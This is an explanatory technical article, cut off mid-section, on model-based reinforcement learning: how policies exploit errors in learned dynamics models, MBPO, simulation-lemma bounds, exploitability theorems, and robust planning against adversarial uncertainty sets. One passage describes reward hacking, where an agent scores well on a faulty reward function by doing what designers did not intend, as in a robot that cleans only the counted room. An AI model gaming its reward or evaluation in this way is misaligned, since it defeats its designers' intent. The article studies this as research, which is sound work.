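# Adversarial dynamics models in model-based reinforcement learning: training policies against the errors of a learned model

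## Learned dynamics models and how policies exploit their errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Trial and error is expensive on a physical system, since a robot may fall thousands of times before it walks. Model-based reinforcement learning reduces the number of real trials by letting the agent practise inside a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. But every learned model contains errors, and the agent can learn behaviour that earns reward in the model because of them. One defence is an adversarial dynamics model, a version of the model that its designers have made deliberately unfavourable to the agent, within limits. The agent trains against this version so that behaviour which depends on an error in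 its favour no longer earns high reward.

Many papers call the dynamics model a world model. In model-based reinforcement learning, the term means a transition function plus a reward predictor, but elsewhere in AI it also covers video generators and general-purpose simulators (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). The work on adversarial dynamics models uses the narrower sense.

### The decision problem

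Hopper, a common test case in this field, is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Three hinges connect its torso, thigh, leg and foot. At each time step the agent receives 11 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body parts, and sets the torque at each hinge, as Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) describe in *RRLS*, a suite of robustness tests. The agent earns reward for moving forward, and the attempt ends if the robot falls.

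Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the 11 numbers have to contain everything about Hopper's past that affects its next state.

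A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. The value of a state and a first action together, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. These values are unknown in advance, so most modern algorithms train a network, called the critic, to estimate them. The critic learns from the consistency condition that Q(s, a) should equal the reward received plus γ times the value of the next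 state.

### Fitting the model

The dynamics model is a neural network that takes in a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state and reward. In the common design this distribution is a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance for each predicted number. Training follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights until the transitions in the dataset are as probable as possible under the model. For one predicted number with true outcome y, mean μ and standard deviation σ, this amounts to minimising

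$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

The first term penalizes errors in the mean. A larger σ reduces that penalty but increases the second term, so where there is data, σ ends up close to the actual size of the errors. Where the dataset has no transitions, the loss constrains neither μ nor σ, and the model's outputs are extrapolation.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, train an ensemble of seven networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network outputs a variance that represents noise in the environment. Uncertainty from limited data is measured by disagreement between the networks, because networks trained on different resamples tend to disagree more where data are scarce.

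### Model-based policy optimisation

The algorithm that Janner and colleagues built on this ensemble, model-based policy optimisation or MBPO, is the base on which much of the later work on adversarial models rests. It repeats a cycle:

1. Fit the ensemble to all real transitions so far.
2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
3. Pick states at random from the stored real data. From each one, run the current policy inside the model for k steps, drawing one ensemble member at random for every prediction, and store the imagined transitions separately.
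4. Update the policy many times on the imagined transitions.

The updates use soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, which needs no dynamics model of its own. It alternates between adjusting the critic to better satisfy the consistency condition above and shifting the policy's probability towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. The policy also receives a bonus for randomness so that it continues to explore.

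Rollouts, the imagined sequences in step 3, are short because errors compound. A slightly wrong prediction becomes the input to the next one, and after a few hundred steps the imagined Hopper may be in a posture the real one would never reach. MBPO therefore imagines many short sequences that branch from real states throughout the task, rather than a few full attempts, each up to 1,000 steps long.

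MBPO generates far more imagined transitions than real ones. On Hopper, it launches 400 rollouts for each real step. The rollouts are one step long for the first 20 epochs, then lengthen linearly to 15 steps by epoch 100. Each epoch has 1,000 real steps, so an early epoch adds 400,000 imagined transitions and a late one adds up to six million. With this extra data, MBPO needs fewer real steps to learn. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million.

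That record depends on the benchmark. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) confirmed that MBPO beats soft actor-critic on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the collection used for the original results. They then tested it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. On six of these, MBPO's policy never improved on a random one, although soft actor-critic alone learned all six. Model error settled well below 25% of the size of the true outcome on the Gym tasks, but above 25% on the six failed tasks and above 100% on the hopping tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil called the gap fundamental, which now looks too strong because *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) reports two changes to MBPO that let it outperform soft actor-critic on all but two of the Control Suite tasks in its comparison.

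### Model exploitation

Model exploitation happens when a policy scores well in the learned model because of the model's errors, but does worse in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores strictly higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper also proves that exploitability is nearly unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

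No malice or cleverness on the agent's part is necessary, only selection. Suppose Hopper has ten actions available in some state, and all ten have a true value of exactly 0. The model's estimate of each is off by an independent error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate, taken alone, is unbiased. Now the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The probability that all ten estimates fall below x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and so the expected value of the highest one is

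$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54$$

with φ the normal density. The agent expects 1.54 and gets 0. The whole difference is error, and the chance that the winning estimate is above zero is 1,023 in 1,024.

The errors also lead the agent to choose worse actions. If one of the ten actions has a true value of 1 and the other nine have a true value of 0, the agent ranks the best action first only about 34% of the time. In the other 66%, it prefers a worse action, which is the reversed ranking defined above.

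The inflation accumulates over many steps. Suppose that every state has ten actions like the original ones, that the errors are in the predicted reward, and that actions do not affect the next state. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 1.54 × 100 = 154 for a policy whose real return is 0.

More optimisation makes this worse in two ways. First, a longer search tries more candidates, and the expected maximum grows with their number, though slowly, roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number. It is about 2.5 for a hundred candidates and 3.2 for a thousand, with the true value still 0. Second, and probably more important, the search favours actions for which the model is inaccurate. Suppose nine of the ten actions are well represented in the data, with an error of only 0.1, and one is almost absent, with an error of 3. Choosing at random would select the unfamiliar action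 10% of the time. Choosing the highest estimate selects it about 48% of the time, and its estimate then averages about 2.5. Optimisation therefore pulls the policy out of the region where the model is accurate. This is distribution shift, a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that the policy meets, and here the training process itself produces it.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble reduces the overestimate somewhat. If seven networks had fully independent errors, averaging them would cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.38 and the expected overestimate from 1.54 to 0.58. The actual reduction is smaller because all seven learn from samples of the same data, which has the same gaps, so their errors are correlated.

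The amount of exploitation varies considerably in practice. Janner and colleagues compared a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real simulator and found them highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns. They attribute these results to the short rollouts. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also reports that predicted and actual returns stayed close on Acrobot Swingup, a task with a two-link pendulum, and gives the short prediction horizon as the probable reason. In both cases, the agent could keep collecting real data during training.

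### Why a fixed dataset cannot correct the error

In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps collecting data from the environment as it learns. This partly corrects exploitation, because the new data expose the errors that attract the policy. When the agent tries the action with the inflated estimate, Hopper falls, the fall is added to the dataset, and refitting the model lowers the estimate.

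Offline reinforcement learning removes this loop. The agent has a fixed dataset of past transitions and cannot act until training is over, which suits settings such as hospitals and factories, where an experimental policy could do harm. The overrated action stays overrated because no new transition contradicts it. Further rollouts do not help, because they come from the same model and repeat the same mistake. The usual check on held-out data does not reveal the problem either, because that data comes from the same source as the training data and misses the same states and actions. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) describes this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the dataset contains the states and actions that a policy would visit. If coverage is incomplete, the model will inevitably be inaccurate somewhere, and plain policy optimisation can exploit that inaccuracy.

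Several offline methods, including RAMBO, follow MBPO but omit the step that collects new data. Short rollouts then protect less against model errors than they did online. A one-step rollout begins in a real state, but the action comes from the current policy, and the dataset may contain nothing like that action in that state. Offline methods therefore add pessimism, a deliberate underestimate of value where data are scarce. Some subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward, and RAMBO trains the dynamics model to lower the policy's value.

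### Two meanings of robustness

Papers on adversarial models nearly all promise "robustness", but they use the word for protection against two different gaps.

*Model error* is the gap between the learned model and the environment that supplied the data. For example, the model may predict that Hopper's foot grips at an angle where it actually slips. Rigter and colleagues address this gap, since they train their policy in a model and then run it in the environment that generated the dataset.

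*Environment change* is a difference between the environment an agent trained in and the one it later operates in. For example, the agent's model of the original Hopper may be excellent, but the robot now has a heavier torso or stands on a slicker floor. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) addresses environment change. Its agent trains online in an ordinary simulator and is then tested in altered copies of it.

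Methods for handling model error are easy to confuse with methods for handling environment change because the mathematics is nearly the same. Both define a set of possible dynamics around a learned model and look for a policy that does well under the worst member. For model error, the set must contain the true environment that produced the data, and it can shrink towards a single point as more data with good coverage becomes available. A set meant for environment change must instead contain the conditions of future use, and no amount of data from the training environment can determine how large it should be. Success on one problem is therefore weak evidence of success on the other.

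### The test beds

Nearly all the experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Besides Hopper, the usual robots are HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Both move in two dimensions, and for each the policy observes 17 numbers and sets six torques. Ant moves in three dimensions and has eight torques.

For offline learning the standard benchmark is D4RL, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced in *D4RL*. It pairs fixed datasets with the simulators that produced them, so its scores measure protection against model error and not against environment change. The locomotion datasets differ in the policy behind them:

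| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions for Hopper, 2020 release |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a soft actor-critic policy from partway through training | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything recorded in training up to the medium level | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | half expert data, half data from a weaker policy | 2,000,000 |

Raw returns differ greatly between robots, and so D4RL rescales them:

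$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100, though a policy can exceed 100. Scores are comparable only within one version of the benchmark. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default for offline reinforcement learning but depends on software that nobody maintains. Their new locomotion datasets use stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's reference expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 is harder to reach.

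AntMaze, also part of D4RL, puts the Ant robot in one of three mazes (umaze, medium or large) and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the "diverse" datasets the robot walks between random locations, and in the "play" datasets it walks between hand-picked ones, which may not include the test goal. A good policy has to stitch together parts of different trajectories. The score is effectively the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. A planner chose the waypoints for every recorded trajectory, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that this narrows the data's coverage.

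Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) designed *NeoRL* to be closer to industrial practice, where operators act cautiously and records are short. Its data come from policies at about 25%, 50% and 75% of expert return, in sets of 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories. The tasks cover three MuJoCo robots as well as simulated industrial control, stock trading and energy storage in buildings. On nearly half of the tasks, imitating the recorded behaviour beat the offline algorithms. A successor, NeoRL2, adds time delays and outside disturbances, according to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026).

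Robustness to changes in the environment needs separate tests. The experimenter trains a policy in the unaltered simulator, then changes a physical constant and measures the return without further training. Herremans and colleagues vary torso mass and friction on Hopper and Walker2d. The newer version of their work, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, changes two constants at once. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) lists in full a protocol with wide ranges, which varies Hopper's friction from 0.1 to 3.0 around a reference of 1.0, and its torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0. The reference mass is 3.53, so every torso in that test is lighter than the standard one.

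## How much harm a given model error can do

A model that is wrong by 1% at every step can overstate a policy's return by a factor of two. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 per step until Hopper falls. In the model Hopper never falls, but in the real environment it has a 1% chance of falling at each step. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 100, while the real return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

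### The simulation lemma

The general limit on such losses is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it while studying how much experience an agent needs to act well. It compares two decision problems, such as a real environment and a learned model, that share their states, actions and discount factor and have rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, from 0 to 1. Then, for every policy and every starting state, the true value V and the model's value V̂ satisfy

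$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. It indicates how slowly discounting shrinks rewards, but rewards beyond it still count. By Kearns and Singh's formula, an agent with γ = 0.99 must count about 460 steps to guarantee a total within 1 of the full return.

A reward error costs at most ε_R per step, and the discounted steps add up to one factor of the horizon. A transition error costs more because it puts the agent in the wrong state, and everything the agent earns from there on may be different. That future is worth up to 1/(1 − γ). The same error can happen again at every later step, which supplies the second factor. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a university lecture, derives an exact identity in which both factors are visible:

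$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}\,(P - \hat P)\,V^\pi$$

P and P̂ are the matrices of real and modelled transition probabilities, and P̂^π is the modelled matrix when the policy π chooses the actions. The product (P − P̂)V^π is the error of a single step, measured in future reward. The inverse matrix equals I + γP̂^π + (γP̂^π)² + …, so multiplying by it adds up the one-step errors along the whole imagined path.

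The error in a policy's value can grow with the square of the horizon, while the error of an estimated transition probability falls only with the square root of the number of samples. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy in value therefore grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. That many samples give accurate values for every policy at once. Jamieson also shows that the third power is enough for finding a single near-optimal policy. The method that achieves this plans in the estimated model without pessimism, and no algorithm can do better except by logarithmic factors. But the method needs equally many samples from every state and action, which a fixed dataset rarely provides.

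For larger errors the lemma is far too gloomy. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 990 in a return that cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the cause. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step, and after enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They track instead how much the real and imagined state distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)^t remains. This gives

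$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The Hopper example above reaches this bound exactly. Lobel and Parr prove tightness with the same construction, a rewarding state that is permanent in one problem and leaks into a worthless state in the other. For γ = 0.99 and correct rewards, the two versions compare as follows:

| δ | Original lemma | Tight bound |
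|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

For small errors the two nearly agree, so the square is real and not an artefact of a careless proof.

Both versions of the bound apply to one fixed policy. An agent that trains in the model picks the policy with the highest predicted return, and Lobel and Parr show that its real loss relative to the best policy is at most twice the bound. The factor of two arises because the model may overestimate the chosen policy by the full bound and underestimate the best one by as much. At δ = 0.01 this guarantees very little, since it allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

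The lemma does not require either problem to be a learned model, so it also applies when the environment changes. In that case, δ is the difference between the training environment and a later one.

### The MBPO bound

In practice nobody can measure δ, because datasets rarely have full coverage. Janner and colleagues therefore based their analysis of MBPO on two quantities that are easier to measure or control:

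$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{4\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here η is the policy's real return, η̂ is its return in the model, and r_max is the largest reward. The model error ε_m is the total variation distance between real and predicted outcomes, averaged over the states the data-collecting policy visits at a given time step, at the time step where this average is largest. It can be estimated from held-out data collected by that policy. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance in any state between the action probabilities of the new policy and the data-collecting policy. If an update raises the return in the model by more than the two subtracted terms, the real return also rises.

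The bound multiplies policy shift (ε_π) by the squared horizon, as it does model error (ε_m), because a different action leads to a different state and the difference persists. Policy shift counts twice because the proof uses the data-collecting policy as an intermediate step. Moving from the new policy to the old one in the real environment adds ε_π, and moving from there to the new policy in the model adds ε_m + ε_π. The last term of the bound covers the immediate difference in reward between the actions. The same argument extends to a pessimistic auxiliary model used alongside the first.

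Even with a perfect model (ε_m = 0), a policy shift of just 0.01 makes the subtracted terms add up to 400 when γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, four times the largest possible return. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) objects that an algorithm with a nearly perfect model ought to search among all policies, whereas a bound of this form keeps it close to the old one. The paper also argues that designers can use such bounds to decide how to train a model, but not when to trust it.

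Short rollouts improve matters, though less than one might hope. For rollouts of k steps that branch from real states, Janner and colleagues' penalty simplifies to

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Model error is now multiplied by k and only one factor of the horizon. But each extra model step adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) inside the brackets and removes at most ε_π/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore best at k = 0, when the model is not used at all, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge.

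The theorem motivated the algorithm, but they justified using a model with measurements. They trained models on data from one policy and measured the error as the policy moved away. The error grew more slowly when the model had more data, so the pessimistic assumption behind the 2ε_π was too strong. If a designer can estimate the model's error on the current policy directly, the penalty for an extra step is that error alone, and the first imagined step is worth taking whenever the error is smaller than ε_π. The experiments on Hopper also favoured short rollouts. One-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of the full schedule. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

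### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

A policy search only needs the model to rank policies correctly, so it doesn't strictly need a limit on the error in predicted returns. If a model overestimates every policy's return by 20, the search still finds the best policy. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the size of a model's transition error does not determine whether its rankings are correct. A model can predict the wrong next state every time, a total variation distance of 1, and still give every policy its exact value, for instance when the wrong state is worth as much as the right one. An arbitrarily small transition error can also reverse the ranking of two actions that are almost tied.

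The definition of exploitability from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns order alone. In symbols, with J for the real return and Ĵ for the return in the model, some pair of policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The main theorem shows that a model is exploitable whenever three conditions hold. Both sets of dynamics must be non-trivial, meaning that neither gives all policies the same return. They must also be non-equivalent, meaning that they rank some policies differently. The set of available policies must contain an open subset, that is, some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. A flexible stochastic policy normally meets this third condition, but a finite list of policies does not.

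The proof uses the gradients of the real return J and the predicted return Ĵ. At any policy, each gradient is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises its return fastest. If the two directions differ at all, some third direction raises one return and lowers the other. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14), they are only about 8 degrees apart, but a small step along (1, −8) raises the real return in proportion to 1 and changes the predicted return in proportion to 0.99 − 1.12 = −0.13. The two dynamics therefore give opposite rankings to a policy a short step forward along this direction and a policy a short step back. If the gradients are exactly opposed, moving along either one produces such a pair.

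The remaining case is that the gradients point the same way everywhere in the open subset. A policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and if two such functions agree on a small open region, they agree everywhere. The paper proves that if the gradients align like this, the two dynamics must rank all policies identically, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

Reversals can occur even among good policies. The policies within any fixed margin of the optimum contain an open subset, so the theorem applies to them unchanged. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic.

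The definition comes from work on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score on a faulty reward function by doing something its designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but its reward counts only the attic, so cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. They proved that hackability is nearly unavoidable when all stochastic policies are available. Their proof relies on return being linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, with the rewards as weights. A change in the dynamics changes how often those visits occur, so the exploitability theorem needed a new proof, which recovers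 the result on rewards as a special case.

The parallel with reward hacking does not fully hold for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, some non-trivial pair of reward functions is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no matching guarantee for dynamics and leaves open which finite sets are safe.

### The safe horizon

Since a reversal of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 50 under this definition, the paper adds a graded version. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies both inequalities by more than ε: the real environment favours one policy by more than ε, and the model favours the other by more than ε. With correct rewards between 0 and 1, and δ defined as in the simulation lemma, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

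$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound, B, on the model's error for each policy. If one policy is better than another by more than ε, the model can predict that it is worse by more than ε only if its errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε. Those errors add up to at most 2B, so this reversal cannot happen when B ≤ ε. H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

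With ε = 1, the formula for the safe horizon reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, or γ of about 0.91, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101 steps, or γ of about 0.99. Making the horizon about ten times longer therefore requires reducing the model error by a factor of 100.

That requirement comes partly from the fixed tolerance, since a reversal of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible return, the condition B ≤ ε becomes (h − 1)δ ≤ 1/9, where h is the effective horizon. The safe horizon then grows in proportion to 1/δ, and γ = 0.99 requires an error of at most about 0.0011.

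*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this bound is the best possible in terms of δ alone, by constructing a pair of two-state problems that reaches it. Typical reversals can be much smaller than the bound, and δ predicts their size poorly. In the paper's three-state problems at γ = 0.9, the largest reversal for one pair of models with δ = 0.81 was 0.66, while the bound allowed 8.79. Another pair had a smaller error, δ = 0.64, but a much larger reversal, 4.35. A third pair, with δ = 0.40, had none.

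The main problem with δ is that it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those no sensible policy would reach. A completely wrong prediction in one state sets δ to 1 and cuts the safe horizon for ε = 1 to two steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a version of the simulation lemma that averages the error over the states and actions a policy visits. This average better reflects the harm the errors can do, but it changes with the policy, and exploitation raises it. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) say that exploitation in practice concentrates where the model is uncertain, and in a maze they found high uncertainty in the regions where their model made mistakes. The exploitability theorem does not establish where the reversals occur or that training will find them.

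The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas Hopper's are continuous. MuJoCo's next state is a single point, and a Gaussian prediction gives any single point zero probability, so the total variation distance between them is 1 however accurate the model is. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) avoids this problem for deterministic dynamics by measuring how far the predicted state is from the real one. Its bound has separate terms for reward error and dynamics error, but it holds only if small differences between states grow more slowly under the policy than discounting shrinks them. Hopper probably violates that condition near a fall, where a slight change in foot angle can determine whether the robot stays up.

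## Planning against the worst model in a set

A planner that cannot rely on one model can plan with many. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of dynamics any of which might be the real one. It judges each policy by its return under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi, P)$$

J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P. Suppose policy A has an expected return of 100 under the nominal model and 20 under the worst model in the set, while policy B has returns of 80 and 60. Ordinary planning selects A, and robust planning selects B.

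The objective guards against uncertainty about the dynamics but not against low returns that occur by chance. J is an average over runs, so a policy that earns 0 or 200 with equal probability scores the same as one that always earns 100. For this reason, Rigter (2022) treats the two kinds of risk separately in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar, and also Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to compute robust policies efficiently for sets of models with a particular structure, as *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) recounts.

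The formula also describes a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy to raise the return and an adversary picks dynamics from the set to lower it. "Adversary" is only a name for the minimisation. Ordinary planning favours model errors that inflate the policy's predicted return, whereas the minimisation selects errors that reduce it.

### Rectangular sets

For an arbitrary set, even the inner minimum can be impractical to compute. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the classic problem of whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. In the proof, the agent has no choices, starts at one node, and receives a reward of 1 for each visit to that node. The adversary sets the probabilities of moving along the network's links, and the probabilities into each node must sum to 1, as must those out of it. The adversary lowers the return by delaying the agent's next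 visit to the start, and the longest possible delay is a tour through all the other nodes. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, and no known algorithm can determine that efficiently for every large network.

The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming probabilities, which links the nodes. A set is rectangular if it has no such links, so the adversary can choose the next-state distribution for each state and action separately. The name comes from geometry, since the range of one coordinate in a rectangle does not depend on the other. A typical rectangular set allows, for each state and action, any next-state distribution within a fixed distance of the nominal model's prediction.

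With a rectangular set 𝒫, made up of a separate set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action, the robust value of a state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

This is the usual dynamic programming recursion with a small minimisation inside it. An algorithm can start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state to get a new V, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to reduce it by a factor of 100. The resulting policy is deterministic, needs no memory, and is the best from every starting state.

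The recursion fails for other sets because it lets the adversary choose the worst case for each state separately. Suppose the only unknown is the friction of Hopper's floor. Low friction might hurt most at push-off, and high friction when the foot drags. The recursion would use low friction in one state and high friction in the other, although no floor in the set has both. It therefore solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones for which the recursion always works. These include sets with a weaker form of rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but can link its choices for different actions in that state.

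### The price in pessimism

One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a fork in the road that the agent reaches again and again. One road leads to a reward of 1, the other leads to nothing, and both lead back to the fork. The set contains two models, one for each possible position of the good road. An agent that always chose correctly would earn about 49.7 at γ = 0.99. What it can guarantee depends on when the adversary has to decide:

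| When the adversary decides which road pays | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| once, before the first step | 49.3 |
| at every visit, before the agent chooses | 24.9 |
| at every visit, after the agent chooses | 0 |

If the adversary's choice is permanent, the agent can pick a road at random and remember the result, which loses half of one reward on average. If the adversary chooses again each time, remembering doesn't help, and the agent can do no better than pick at random. In the last row, the fully rectangular case, the adversary can make whichever road the agent takes the bad one. This is equivalent to a world where neither road gives a reward, which neither of the original two models describes.

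This freedom can lower an agent's return even when the agent has nothing to learn. Grand-Clément gives a second example with two states, a single action and a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. One model always sends the agent to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and the set also includes every mixture of the two. At γ = 0.99, the worst fixed mixture gives a return of about 50 out of a possible 100. An adversary that alternates between the two models reduces it to 0. Making the set rectangular has the same effect, because the adversary can then combine one model's prediction for the first state with the other's for the second.

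If the set is rectangular, choosing a new model at every step gives the adversary no extra power against a memoryless policy, because the worst choice for a given state and action is the same at every visit. A policy trained against such a set is therefore also protected against dynamics that change from step to step. This protection may be reasonable for a robot whose floor keeps changing, but it is excessive for one whose torso is 20% heavier throughout.

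Planning against the worst model in a rectangular set is too cautious about model error because it assumes that the model is wrong in the worst direction everywhere at once. Suppose a policy visits 100 state-action pairs equally often, and the model's value estimate at each has an independent error with standard deviation 1. A rectangular set that allows errors of two standard deviations at every pair lowers the estimate of the policy's average value by 2. But independent errors mostly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and a drop of 2 is 20 standard deviations. Real model errors are correlated, which makes the worst case less improbable than in this example, though still unlikely. Rigter objects more generally that a worst-case policy may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in a single, highly unlikely case.

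### One budget for the whole dataset

A designer can instead limit the average departure from the nominal model over all the transitions in a dataset, as RAMBO's theory does for offline learning. The adversary can then change the model more on the transitions where this most reduces the policy's return, as long as the average stays within the limit.

Suppose one in every 100 recorded transitions is an awkward landing, and the limit is a total variation distance of 0.01. If the limit applies to each state and action separately, the adversary can make a fall after an awkward landing at most one percentage point more likely. If it applies to the average, the adversary can leave the other 99 unchanged and make a fall certain after every awkward landing. With the same limit, the averaged set is larger, because any model that stays within the limit everywhere also stays within it on average.

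State-action pairs that are missing from the dataset do not affect the average, so the adversary can predict anything for them. In offline learning this is largely intended, since the policy ought to avoid those pairs. But the average also does not account for how much evidence there is for each prediction. A dataset of a million transitions contains 10,000 awkward landings, which is ample evidence that they do not always end in a fall.

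An averaged budget also violates rectangularity, because any budget the adversary uses in one state is unavailable in others. The recursion above therefore no longer computes the exact worst case, and practical algorithms have to approximate it.

### Three ways to measure the departure

The size of a set of models is hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure defines it. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its nominal value is 9.

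Under a total variation limit of 0.1, the adversary can move 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other, no matter how far apart the two states are physically. The worst move is from success to failure, which raises the probability of failure to 0.2 and lowers the value to 8.

A KL limit of 0.1 uses the divergence

$$D(P\,\|\,\hat P) = \sum_{s'} P(s') \ln \frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}$$

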